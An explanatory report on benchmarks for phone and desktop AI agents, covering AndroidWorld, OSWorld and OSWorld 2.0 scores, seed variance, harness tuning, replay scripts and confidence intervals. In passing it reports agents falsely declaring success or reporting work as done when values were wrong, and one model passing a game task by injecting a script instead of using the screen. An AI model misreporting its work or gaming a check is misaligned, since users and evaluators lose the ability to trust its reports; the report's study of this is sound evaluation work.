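Rawles and colleagues' own agent, M3A (Multimodal Autonomous Agent for Android), receives a prompt with the available actions, advice on operating a phone and a list of the elements on the screen. One version also receives a screenshot with numbered boxes. M3A writes short notes after each action, and these become its memory of the episode.

The researchers also tested M3A-Simple, which lacks the advice and the notes, and SeeAct, an agent other researchers designed for websites. Each agent ran once, with the same seed. The table also lists their scores on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of small web-page exercises the researchers adapted to run on Android. The scores are percentages.

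| Agent | Model | Input | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | Screen | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree | 30.6 | 59.7 |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and screenshot | 25.4 | 67.7 |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree | 19.4 | 57.4 |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree and screenshot | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| M3A | Gemma 2 | Tree | 9.5 | 45.6 |
| M3A-Simple | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree | 19.8 | 67.7 |
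| SeeAct | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and screenshot | 15.5 | 66.1 |

The advice and the notes raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on AndroidWorld by 11 points. On the much simpler web exercises, the version without them did better.

With GPT-4 Turbo, adding the screenshot hurt on AndroidWorld and helped on the web exercises. Rawles and colleagues suggest that screenshots matter more on the web because the accessibility tree is often incomplete there. That doesn't explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with screenshots on AndroidWorld and worse with them on the web exercises. GPT-4 Turbo's gap on AndroidWorld is also only six of 116 tasks, and the same agent's score can change by that much when the seed changes. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and o4-mini with and without screenshots on 75 tasks in 25 common apps, and screenshots gave a marginal advantage.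 The text-only agent's lead in 2024 is therefore weak evidence for leaving screenshots out.

Rawles and colleagues sorted M3A's mistakes by cause. Some were perception errors, such as misreading whether the "All-day" box was ticked while creating a calendar event. Others were reasoning errors. When asked to create a note, the agent acted as if it had already entered the note's name, typed the body into the name field and never recovered. Some mistakes came from missing knowledge of how an app works. When asked to delete every note, the agent kept searching for a "delete all" button that doesn't exist, although it could have deleted the notes one by one. The rest were grounding errors, such as adding text at the bottom of a note instead of the top.

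The agents also struggled when they had to remember something from an earlier screen. In one task, the agent reveals a few numbers, one per button press, and must multiply them. In others, it must copy a receipt from an image into a note. SeeAct recorded its actions but not their results, and it often kept scrolling until it reached the step limit.

### Where the human score comes from

The human score of 80.0% comes from two software engineers who worked on the emulator with only the task descriptions and one attempt per task. Most of their errors came from misreading a task or from slips such as a wrong file extension. Others came from unfamiliar apps that they could not work out on the first try.

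Practice removes these mistakes. An engineer who repeated the tasks, or who used Markor and Broccoli every day, would probably score well above 80%. Two people are also too few to estimate how well phone users in general would do.

Some human failures may have come from strict checks. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report*, by the developers of an automation tool, describes a task that asks for a merged note with a given name. Markor can add the extension ".md" to that name, and Midscene changed the check to accept the result. A person who left the app's default in place could have failed the task under the original check.

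An agent that scores above 80% has therefore outscored two people who were seeing the tasks for the first time, while its developers have often spent months on the same 116 templates.

### What changes with the seed

Rawles and colleagues ran their best agent, M3A with GPT-4 Turbo and the accessibility tree, on three further seeds. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%, an average of 29.0%. The lowest and highest scores differ by eight tasks, although only details such as names, dates and amounts had changed.

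To see why, they picked five tasks and ran each 20 times with one seed and 20 times with different seeds. The agent never added an expense or edited a note with the single seed, but it solved both tasks fairly often with different seeds, and both differences were statistically significant.

The cause in the expense app is a row of categories that runs off the side of the screen. "Housing" and "Social" are visible immediately, but "Food" appears only after a sideways scroll. The agent never learned to scroll the row, so it failed whenever the seed produced a hidden category. The note-editing task also varies with the seed. Sometimes the agent must add a line at the top or bottom, and sometimes it must replace the whole text, which means selecting and deleting it first.

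Depending on the seed, a tester who ran only one would have either missed the fault or concluded that the agent can't add expenses. Rawles and colleagues recommend reporting the average over several seeds, but their main results use one seed for consistency with earlier work. They also tested the agent on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, where it scored 28.4%, so changing the device mattered no more than changing the seed.

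An agent's score can vary between runs with identical settings. Lim and colleagues ran six models four times each with the same seeds, apps and starting snapshot. Two models completed the same number of tasks every time, but Qwen3-VL-8B completed between 60 and 66, a spread of five percentage points. Part of the variation comes from timing, because the harness may capture a screen halfway through an animation. Another part comes from leftover state. The phone orders some lists by recent use, so an app's position can depend on which tasks ran before, and the clean-up routines do not reset that order.

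### From 30.6% to 100%

Improvement in the models is easiest to see when the harness is held constant. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) gives baseline scores for newer models, apparently all in M3A: 40.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 56.0% for GPT-5.4. Lim and colleagues ran the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in M3A and got 48.3%, while its predecessor Gemma 2 scored 9.5% when the benchmark launched. Over two years, better models raised M3A's score from about 30% to the mid-50s.

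Changes to the harness account for much of the rest. In *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, a second model predicts in words what each candidate action would change on the screen, and a judge uses the predictions to choose one. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 50.6% to 66.6% and GPT-5.4's from 56.0% to 63.8%. Lim and colleagues found a larger effect with Gemini 3 Flash, which completed 57 of the 116 tasks with a plain prompt and 95 inside MobileRun, a harness that reassesses the screen and revises its plan as it goes.

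Single models that make one call per step have also scored above 80%. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports 87.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, 84.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 81.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 62.0% for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. Harnesses that combine several components have the highest scores. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) presents one such harness, Minitap, which splits the work among several agents, and lists five other systems with reported scores of 100%.

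The table lists some of the developers' own figures, in per cent, with the conditions that matter when comparing them. Pass@3 is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three attempts.

| Agent | Kind | Reported score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A with GPT-4 Turbo | Harness | 30.6 | Tree only, one attempt |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Single model | 69.7 | Screenshot only |
| AutoGLM-Mobile (9B) | Single model | 80.2 | Screenshot and tree |
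| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Single model | 87.1 | – |
| Droidrun | Harness | 91.4 | Screenshot and tree |
| Midscene | Harness | 93.1 (97.4 pass@3) | Repaired set-up and checks |
| AGI-0 | Harness | 97.4 | Screenshot only, models trained on AndroidWorld tasks |
| Minitap | Harness | 98.0 on average (100 pass@3) | Relies on the tree, new seeds |

These rows don't form a ranking, because grounding is easier for an agent that reads the tree than for one with only a screenshot. Minitap's developers say it depends on the tree so heavily that it cannot reliably operate games or apps that draw their own canvas.

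Minitap's 100% is a pass@3 figure. Its average over single attempts was 98.0%, and it solved 94.0% of tasks in all three attempts. Together, these figures imply that seven of the 348 attempts failed, each on a different task. The single-attempt average is still very strong, and because the seeds were new, the agent couldn't have memorised the names and dates. But the templates were the same, so the result doesn't show how the system would do on tasks its developers had never studied.

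*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports that AGI-0's 100% score appears only in a note on the benchmark's leaderboard. According to the same note, AGI-0's models were trained on AndroidWorld tasks. AGI's own report from October 2025 gives a score of 97.4%. Training on the templates is a legitimate way to build an agent for AndroidWorld's 20 apps, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the agent would perform on any other app.

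Midscene is unusually open about what it changed. Some changes only make the test more reliable, such as having the set-up routine wait for the expense app to create its database before writing to it. Others alter what counts as success in 11 tasks. The original check for minimum brightness expected a value of 1, although Android's minimum is 0. Another check now accepts a recipe with no units on its quantities. The answer to a question about the first event "after" a certain time no longer depends on whether an event at exactly that time counts.

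These corrections look reasonable, because an agent that followed the instructions could fail the original versions. But they make the score incomparable with scores from the original code. In its first round, Midscene passed nine of the 11 altered tasks. If it had failed all nine under the old rules, it would have scored 85.3% instead of 93.1%, so the altered checks added at most eight points. The steadier set-up may also have raised the score.

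### What happens when other people run the agents

Developers run their own agents with their own prompts and settings, and most published scores have no outside confirmation. Lim and colleagues partly checked such scores by running over 30 agents in a container, a packaged copy of the AndroidWorld environment that runs the same way on different computers. They also ran some of the agents in an ordinary emulator. The table compares some of their container results with the scores developers had reported, in per cent.

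| Agent | Reported by developer | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| FinalRun | 97.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | 54.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 51.7 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 54.3 |

Two of the six came within about five points of their reported scores, one did better, and three fell short by 19 to 28 points. The large gaps do not prove that the developers overstated their results. Lim and colleagues ran FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0, and their version is M3A plus knowledge about the apps, so both the model and parts of the harness may differ from the developer's. Settings also affect scores, as Qwen3.8-27B completed 46 tasks with reasoning off and about 62 with it on.

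The environment can affect the score as much as the agent does. On the same 116 tasks, Qwen3-VL-30B completed 56 on the ordinary emulator and 27 in the container, while GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 88 and 77. MobileRun, one of the systems with a reported score of 100%, got 81.9% in the container with Gemini Flash 3.0, the highest score in the re-run.

The best agents scored 65 to 82% in the re-runs and 87 to 100% in their developers' reports. An agent's true score probably depends on how much its harness has been tuned for this environment. By either set of figures, the best agents now do at least roughly as well as the two engineers did, whereas no agent came close in 2024.

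### Short tasks from a clean start

*MobileWorld* reports that AndroidWorld tasks average 14.3 steps and that only 11 of them (9.5%) involve more than one app. It describes AndroidWorld as close to saturated, since scores above 90% leave little room to distinguish between strong agents. On the paper's own benchmark, which has longer tasks and more switching between apps, the best harness tested completed 51.7% of tasks.

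AndroidWorld's choice of apps may make its tasks harder in some ways and easier in others. Rawles and colleagues argue that open-source apps can be harder than popular ones, because popular apps have more polished screens and more shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that reproducible benchmarks tend to miss difficulties such as pop-ups, changing feeds, permission prompts and poor accessibility data. The apps also never change, so once a developer learns that the expense categories scroll sideways, a line of advice in the prompt solves that problem for every seed.

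Most AndroidWorld episodes also begin from the home screen, before anything has gone wrong. Lim and colleagues tested how much that helps. They took 80 tasks in which an agent had made a mistake, restored the phone to the moment just after it, and had other agents continue from there. GUI-Owl-32B and Gemini Flash 3.8 performed similarly from a clean start, completing 43 and 41 of the 80 tasks. From the restored mistakes, GUI-Owl-32B completed only 21, while Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 43. MobileRun completed 63 from a clean start and 54 from the restored mistakes.

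## Mouse and keyboard control: OSWorld and other desktop benchmarks

People often want help on a desktop computer when they are halfway through something, with a document open or after a program has crashed. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts its 369 tasks from 302 different states. It became the usual desktop test, and the best score rose from 12% to 90% in a little over two years. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has tasks that take a person hours, and the best agent at its launch completed about a fifth of them.

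### From set-up to check

OSWorld's tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, inside a virtual machine. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve one program, such as the LibreOffice spreadsheet, the Chrome browser or the image editor GIMP, and 101 involve several. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours gathering tasks, many from help forums and tutorials, and writing a check for each.

In one task, the user wants a picture from the desktop, 1.png, copied to wherever the cursor is in an open document. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes the set-up. The whole task runs like this:

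1. The software restores the virtual machine from a saved snapshot, puts the files in place and opens the document in LibreOffice Writer.
2. It presses the down key eight times, which moves the cursor to the ninth line.
3. The agent receives the instruction with a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both, and replies with Python code such as "click(300, 540)".
4. The code runs in the virtual machine, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible or reaches the step limit, which was 15 at launch.
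5. The software saves the open file if necessary and copies it out of the virtual machine.
6. A script scores the file.

For documents, the script usually compares the file with a correct copy or checks particular properties, so here it presumably checks for the picture at the ninth line. Pasting the picture and using the Insert menu count equally. But if the agent first clicks elsewhere in the text, it moves the cursor, whose position was the only record of where the picture should go.

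The script checks other tasks differently. When the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, it reads Chrome's cookie data. When the task is to draft an email, it reads the text in the open message window through the accessibility tree. OSWorld has 134 such checking functions. Unlike AndroidWorld, it doesn't use seeds to vary a task's details between runs, so an agent could in principle pass some tasks by replaying recorded actions.

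Thirty tasks are impossible, often because the user wants a feature that the program does not have. The agent passes these by declaring failure, so an agent that gave up immediately on every task would score 8.1%. At launch, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested scored lower.

### How a desktop differs from a phone

Phone apps have buttons large enough for a finger, and usually one app fills the screen. A desktop screen can show several overlapping windows, and a spreadsheet alone can show hundreds of small cells. A mouse also allows more kinds of action than a finger, including right-clicks, double-clicks and Ctrl-clicks. When OSWorld was released, agents made mistakes with both the crowded screens and the mouse actions. Claude 3 Opus, for example, treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it rather than open it, and mistook column B of a spreadsheet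 for column C.

Window layout also affected performance. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well, succeeding about 51% of the time. When they moved or shrank the windows or covered the screen with unrelated programs, performance fell by 60 to 80%.

The accessibility tree is harder to use on a desktop. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Even after the researchers removed inessential elements, the tree for a single screen took up to about 6,000 tokens in 90% of cases.

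Desktop agents can also do much of their work without the mouse. They can use keyboard shortcuts instead of menus, and they can do many jobs by typing commands in a terminal. When asked to extract the subtitles from a video, GPT-4V opened a terminal and did it with two commands. Another agent cut a video clip with a command, although the instruction was to use GIMP. An OSWorld score therefore reflects both skill at using the screen and skill at writing code, in proportions that depend on the agent.

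### The first results

When OSWorld launched, computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before scored 72.36%, taking a median of 112 seconds per task. The best model, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%. With only a screenshot, no model scored above 5.8%. Humans did about equally well on every kind of task, but the best agent scored 7.6% on tasks involving several programs.

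Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failures from different settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent often wrote a sensible plan and then clicked in the wrong place. It would keep missing until it ran out of steps, or open something unrelated and fail to get back. A test of clicking accuracy would therefore have measured one of the main things that held agents back in 2024.

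### Windows and macOS

Xie and colleagues chose Linux because its programs are free to copy and inspect. They adapted 43 tasks to Windows, but running those versions requires a licence. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) extends the OSWorld framework to Windows, which it describes as the system on 73% of desktop computers. Researchers can use its 154 tasks to test whether an agent developed on Linux also works on Windows, and *Agent S* (2024), a paper on an early harness, did so. Running the benchmark on many virtual machines at once in the cloud cut a full evaluation from more than ten hours to 20 minutes. XLANG Lab later copied this approach for OSWorld.

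The OSWorld team left out macOS because Apple's terms forbid installing it on other companies' computers. macOSWorld, a 2025 benchmark by Pei Yang, Hai Ci and Mike Zheng Shou, covers macOS and has tasks in several languages.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld tasks. About ten people had spent two months on more than 300 problems reported by users, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

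Many problems came from live websites. Some sites detected the agent as a bot and blocked it. Others had changed their layout, so the check looked for something that no longer existed. One task relied on an export button that speedtest.net had since removed, and booking tasks failed once their dates had passed. XLANG Lab replaced some sites, moved booking dates, and rewrote checks to depend less on a page's code.

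Other faults were in the set-up. In the picture task, the software could press the down key before LibreOffice had finished loading. The cursor then stayed in the wrong place, so the agent's starting state did not match the instruction.

A third group of faults caused correct work to be marked as failed. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an answer should pass whether or not the blank line between them is also double-spaced. Another task, to change the background in the code editor VS Code, was labeled "impossible" until an agent did it with an extension. Where possible, XLANG Lab changed the checks rather than the instructions, so that scores would stay roughly continuous with earlier ones.

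XLANG Lab also began running other developers' agents itself before listing their scores as verified, although it accepts detailed records from institutions it trusts. This makes the verified scores easier to compare than the AndroidWorld scores that developers report themselves. However, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets testers skip eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others 369.

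### Verified scores in 2026

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026. The table shows some of them as percentages, all with a limit of 100 steps. The single models worked from screenshots, without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. The harnesses in the table, which XLANG Lab calls "agentic frameworks", could also act through code.

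| Agent | Kind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Harness | 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 86.0 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Harness | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Single model | 83.4 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Harness | 81.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Single model | 80.7 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Single model | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Single model | 72.1 |

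Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about nine points from the Pointer harness. Small gaps in the table mean little because nearly every agent ran only once. Holo3's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points over its two runs.

The step limit matters more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Agents at launch had only 15 steps and faced the unrepaired tasks, so part of the rise from 12% comes from easier conditions. Better agents must still account for most of the rise, because even with 15 steps Sonnet 4.5 scored more than three times the launch record.

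Students who were new to the software scored 72%, and the best agents now score well above that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes a near-perfect OSWorld score to mean that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Finer grading gives somewhat lower scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, against 83.4% on the ordinary check.

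### OSWorld 2.0: jobs that take hours

In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that high scores on the original benchmark overstate progress because its tasks are short and self-contained. Their 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

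To avoid the trouble with live websites, the researchers built 31 sites of their own, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and a bank. They also added two kinds of task that OSWorld lacked. In some, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In others, the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. The simulated user is a language model given only certain facts about the task.

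In one task, the user wants to claim the costs of a conference trip and a talk. An agent worked on it for 493 steps:

- It read the employer's policy to find the account code for each kind of expense.
- It found the receipts in the user's email. One, for four nights' accommodation, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the claim needs the total of $2,353.99.
- It checked the amounts against the bank account.
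- It opened an old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
- It wrote a Python script to assemble three attachments, filled in the form and submitted it.

The agent scored 0.76 out of 1. It used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments.

A pass-or-fail rule would score that attempt the same as doing nothing, so OSWorld 2.0 reports both partial and complete scores, as Android in the Wild does. OSWorld 2.0's partial score is the weighted share of a task's checkpoints that the final state meets, and a task is complete when it meets them all. Tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average.

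Scripts grade most checkpoints. A language model grades the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score and include judgments such as whether an email suits its context.

The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning and several actions allowed per step, completed 20.6% of tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to that average, so the agent earned about 43% (34.2 ÷ 79.4) of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete.

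The next table gives five models' scores on both benchmarks in per cent. The OSWorld 2.0 columns use runs with one action per step, which is why Opus 4.8 scores slightly lower here. The OSWorld-Verified figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Yuan and colleagues, and the others come from Yutori's list.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, complete | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5 | 18.5 | 49.3 |
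| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 4.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3 | 2.8 | 21.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 8.3 | 41.5 |

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score on the short tasks but the second highest on the long ones, where it earns nearly twice the partial credit of the three models ranked just above it on the short tasks. For these models, success on two-minute tasks was a poor predictor of success on hour-long ones.

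Models also did much worse on longer tasks within OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and Opus 4.7 completed 20%. Neither completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks a person could finish in half an hour, 44% had an average partial score below 0.3 across the five models compared.

Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark's development, lists Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* page with a complete score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), last updated on 3 September, gives partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Yutori also lists a model of its own.

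These later figures are only approximate. Yutori gives Opus 5 a partial score of 70.6%, while Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a score of 68.3% from a run by Snorkel, with 31.4% of tasks completed. Yuan and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within one release, because they fix tasks and websites between releases, and the lists do not always name the release. Still, by any of these figures, Opus 5 completes far more tasks than the best agent did in June.

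### Why agents fail on long tasks

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents usually fail because they lose track of requirements, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, or submit work without checking it, rather than because they lack basic skill with the interface or code.

A purchase-order task shows several of these failures. The manager's budget rules are in a team chat when the task begins. While the agent works, new messages add an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Neither failure involved a misplaced click. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing mistakes.

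The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label what happened in each run, and people then checked the labels. A run can have several labels. The table shows the percentage of the 108 runs with each label.

| Label | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result wrong in its details | 95.4 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly declared success | 75.0 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 79.6 |
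| Lost the plan or the goal | 81.5 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| Trouble reading or locating things on the screen | 61.1 | 52.8 | 20.4 | 46.3 |
| Substantial use of the visible interface | 67.6 | 69.4 | 26.9 | 80.6 |

For every model, wrong details and false endings were more common than trouble with the screen, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But trouble with the screen still occurred in about half of the runs by the two Claude models. That label covers misread layouts and selections as well as missed clicks, and it does not mean that the trouble caused the failure.

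GPT-5.5 had the least trouble with the screen, but it also used the screen less than the other models did. In 71% of its runs, it worked mainly through code, files or hidden interfaces. It passed one task, a browser game, by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys, so its score there is little evidence of whether it could play by looking at the screen. A model can therefore seem good at operating an interface partly because it avoids using the interface.

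### What this means for tests of clicking

The strongest models now click accurately on ordinary screens. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents did 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually still reported the work as done.

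A grounding test, in which a model must find where to click in a still screenshot, no longer reveals much about which of these models would finish a long job. It can also miss some clicking failures. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a moving pop-up blocks a hotel booking. An agent can locate the close button correctly in the screenshot and still miss it, because the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives. A still-image test would mark that click as correct. The longer a model takes to respond, the further the pop-up can move, so the same model could pass on a fast server and fail on a slow device.

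Clicking accuracy still matters for weaker models. MiniMax M3 had trouble with the screen in 61% of its runs, and Dong lists click mistakes among the remaining failures on the original OSWorld tasks. A small model that cannot reliably hit the right button will fail at nearly everything else, so a grounding test can usefully rule it out. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model can complete a full task, as shown by the gap between Ferret-UI Lite's results on single-step instructions and on whole AndroidWorld tasks.

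## How far a success rate can be trusted

A success rate is the share of attempted tasks that an agent passed. Users want to know how likely the agent is to complete a similar task on the first try on their own device, and the measured rate can be a poor guide to that. The agent may have seen the right sequence of actions before and only need to repeat it. With about a hundred tasks and one attempt at each, luck can move the score by several points. The checker can also fail correct work or pass faulty work.

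A success rate also depends on the limits the tester sets. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) ran eleven phone agents on AndroidWorld and scored the same runs in two ways. The first count allowed 100 actions and 30 minutes per task, and the second kept only successes within AndroidWorld's own step limits. Zhang's harness, also called ScopeAct, scored 96.3% on the first count and 81.0% on the second, and another harness fell from 91.4% to 62.9%. The first count also used corrected success checks, but these changed at most 12 of any agent's 348 results (3.4 points), so most of the gap comes from the step limits.

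Minitap, the harness with a pass@3 of 100%, ran without AndroidWorld's step limit. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports that 35 of the 193 successful runs by an early version of Minitap used more actions than the benchmark allows.

### A script that never sees the screen

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how much an agent could score from memory alone. For each task, they recorded a leading model's actions in a successful attempt. A script of about 1 MB then repeated the same clicks, taps and keystrokes in order, with no model and no screenshots. The table shows success rates in per cent.

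| Benchmark | Source model | Model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The script solved about two more of OSWorld's 369 tasks, so the two did about equally well there. On MobileWorld, it solved about eight more of the 96 tasks tested. The researchers left out MobileWorld's other 105 tasks, mostly because the servers those tasks need were missing or unstable.

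DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark of 15 phone apps, varies the task details, the data in the app, the app's colours and the agent's starting screen. The script passed only simple navigation tasks there, such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

Claude Opus 4.6 did look at the screen, and it completed 45.7% of tasks in apps that the researchers had built for the test, so the experiment does not show that it had memorised OSWorld. But an OSWorld score alone is not enough to tell whether an agent understands the screen or already knows the answers. A model could learn those answers in training, because developers publish step-by-step records of their OSWorld runs.

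### Why replaying equals pass@k

Suppose an agent completes task i with probability pᵢ and makes k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Otherwise, there is at least one success to record. If the task always starts from the same state and the same actions always have the same effects, replaying that recording always succeeds. Over N tasks, the script's expected score is:

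expected score = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

This is also the expected value of pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) yields a script that scores 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% after three attempts per task. Even an agent that succeeds one time in ten yields a script that scores about 88% after 20 attempts per task. With enough attempts, the script can pass every task that the agent has any chance of solving.

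The gain from extra attempts depends on how consistent the agent is. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@3 is 50%, the same as its single-attempt rate. Real agents fall between this case and one where every task has the same chance of success. The early version of Minitap averaged 83.2% over two runs and solved 90.5% of tasks at least once. With an equal 83.2% chance on every task, it would have solved about 97% at least once. The tiny gain on OSWorld may mean that Opus 4.6 solves most tasks nearly always or nearly never, although some replays may also have failed.

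Pass@k comes from tests of code generation, where it makes sense because a programmer can ask a model for ten versions of a function, test each one separately and keep one that works. The failed versions change nothing, whereas each attempt on a phone changes the phone. Suppose an agent texts the wrong number, then texts the right number with a mistake in the message, and finally sends the right text. It succeeds under pass@3, but a stranger has received one message and the intended recipient has received two.

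A benchmark resets the emulator between attempts, but a user cannot take back a message or a payment, and has no checker to tell them which attempt worked. D'Oro and colleagues therefore argue that single-attempt success is what matters. A stricter measure is the share of tasks solved in every attempt, which was 75.9% for the early Minitap. The same two runs can thus be reported as 75.9% (tasks solved in both), 83.2% (average success per attempt) or 90.5% (tasks solved at least once).

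### What this means for AndroidWorld

D'Oro and colleagues did not run the script on AndroidWorld, whose templates fill in random names, numbers and dates. A recording made with one seed would usually enter the wrong details under another. The recording could still pass tasks whose instructions never change, such as setting the brightness to maximum.

This protection disappears if every run uses the same seed, as in the main results by Rawles and colleagues. Lim and colleagues give some evidence of how well replay works under a fixed seed. They replayed recorded actions to restart agents from earlier mistakes, and this restored the phone reliably in 65 of 80 cases. They used saved snapshots for the other 15. Each replay ended around the first mistake, so replaying a complete episode would probably fail more often. Still, a script that repeats an agent's recorded actions could plausibly earn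 much of that agent's score on AndroidWorld with a fixed seed.

A new random seed changes the names and dates in a task but leaves much of the phone the same. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) kept AndroidWorld's tasks and checks but enlarged the text, rotated the screen, inserted pop-ups, and delayed or dropped some of the agent's actions. Under these conditions, the success rates of eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters fell by 13 to 36 points.

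Every model did worse when the display changed. The models often tapped where a button would have been in the usual layout, then tapped the same spot again. Delayed and dropped actions did the least harm because agents tend to repeat an action that had no visible effect. Pop-ups lowered one model's score by about 2 points and another's by about 30. A score on fresh seeds is therefore good evidence that an agent has not memorised the answers, but weak evidence that it will work on a phone that is set up differently.

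### The part played by chance

Suppose an agent passes 80% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks in one run. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for its true rate. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval, which runs from the centre minus the margin to the centre plus the margin:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² )

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.8 and n = 116, the centre is 0.790 and the margin is 0.072, so the interval runs from about 72% to 86%. Two agents that scored 77% and 83% in single runs could easily be equally good.

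The more familiar interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails for scores of 0% or 100%, giving them a margin of zero. For 116 passes out of 116, the Wilson interval is 96.8% to 100%. This matters for AndroidWorld because all five perfect scores on its public leaderboard come from single runs, according to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*. When D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests with three attempts at each version of a task, the familiar interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

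Both formulas treat every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, but tasks in the same app share screens and controls. An agent that never learns to scroll the row of expense categories can fail several expense tasks for that reason. The score is then a less reliable guide to how the agent would do on other tasks than a score from 116 independent results would be.

A standard correction replaces n with a smaller effective number of tasks:

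effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

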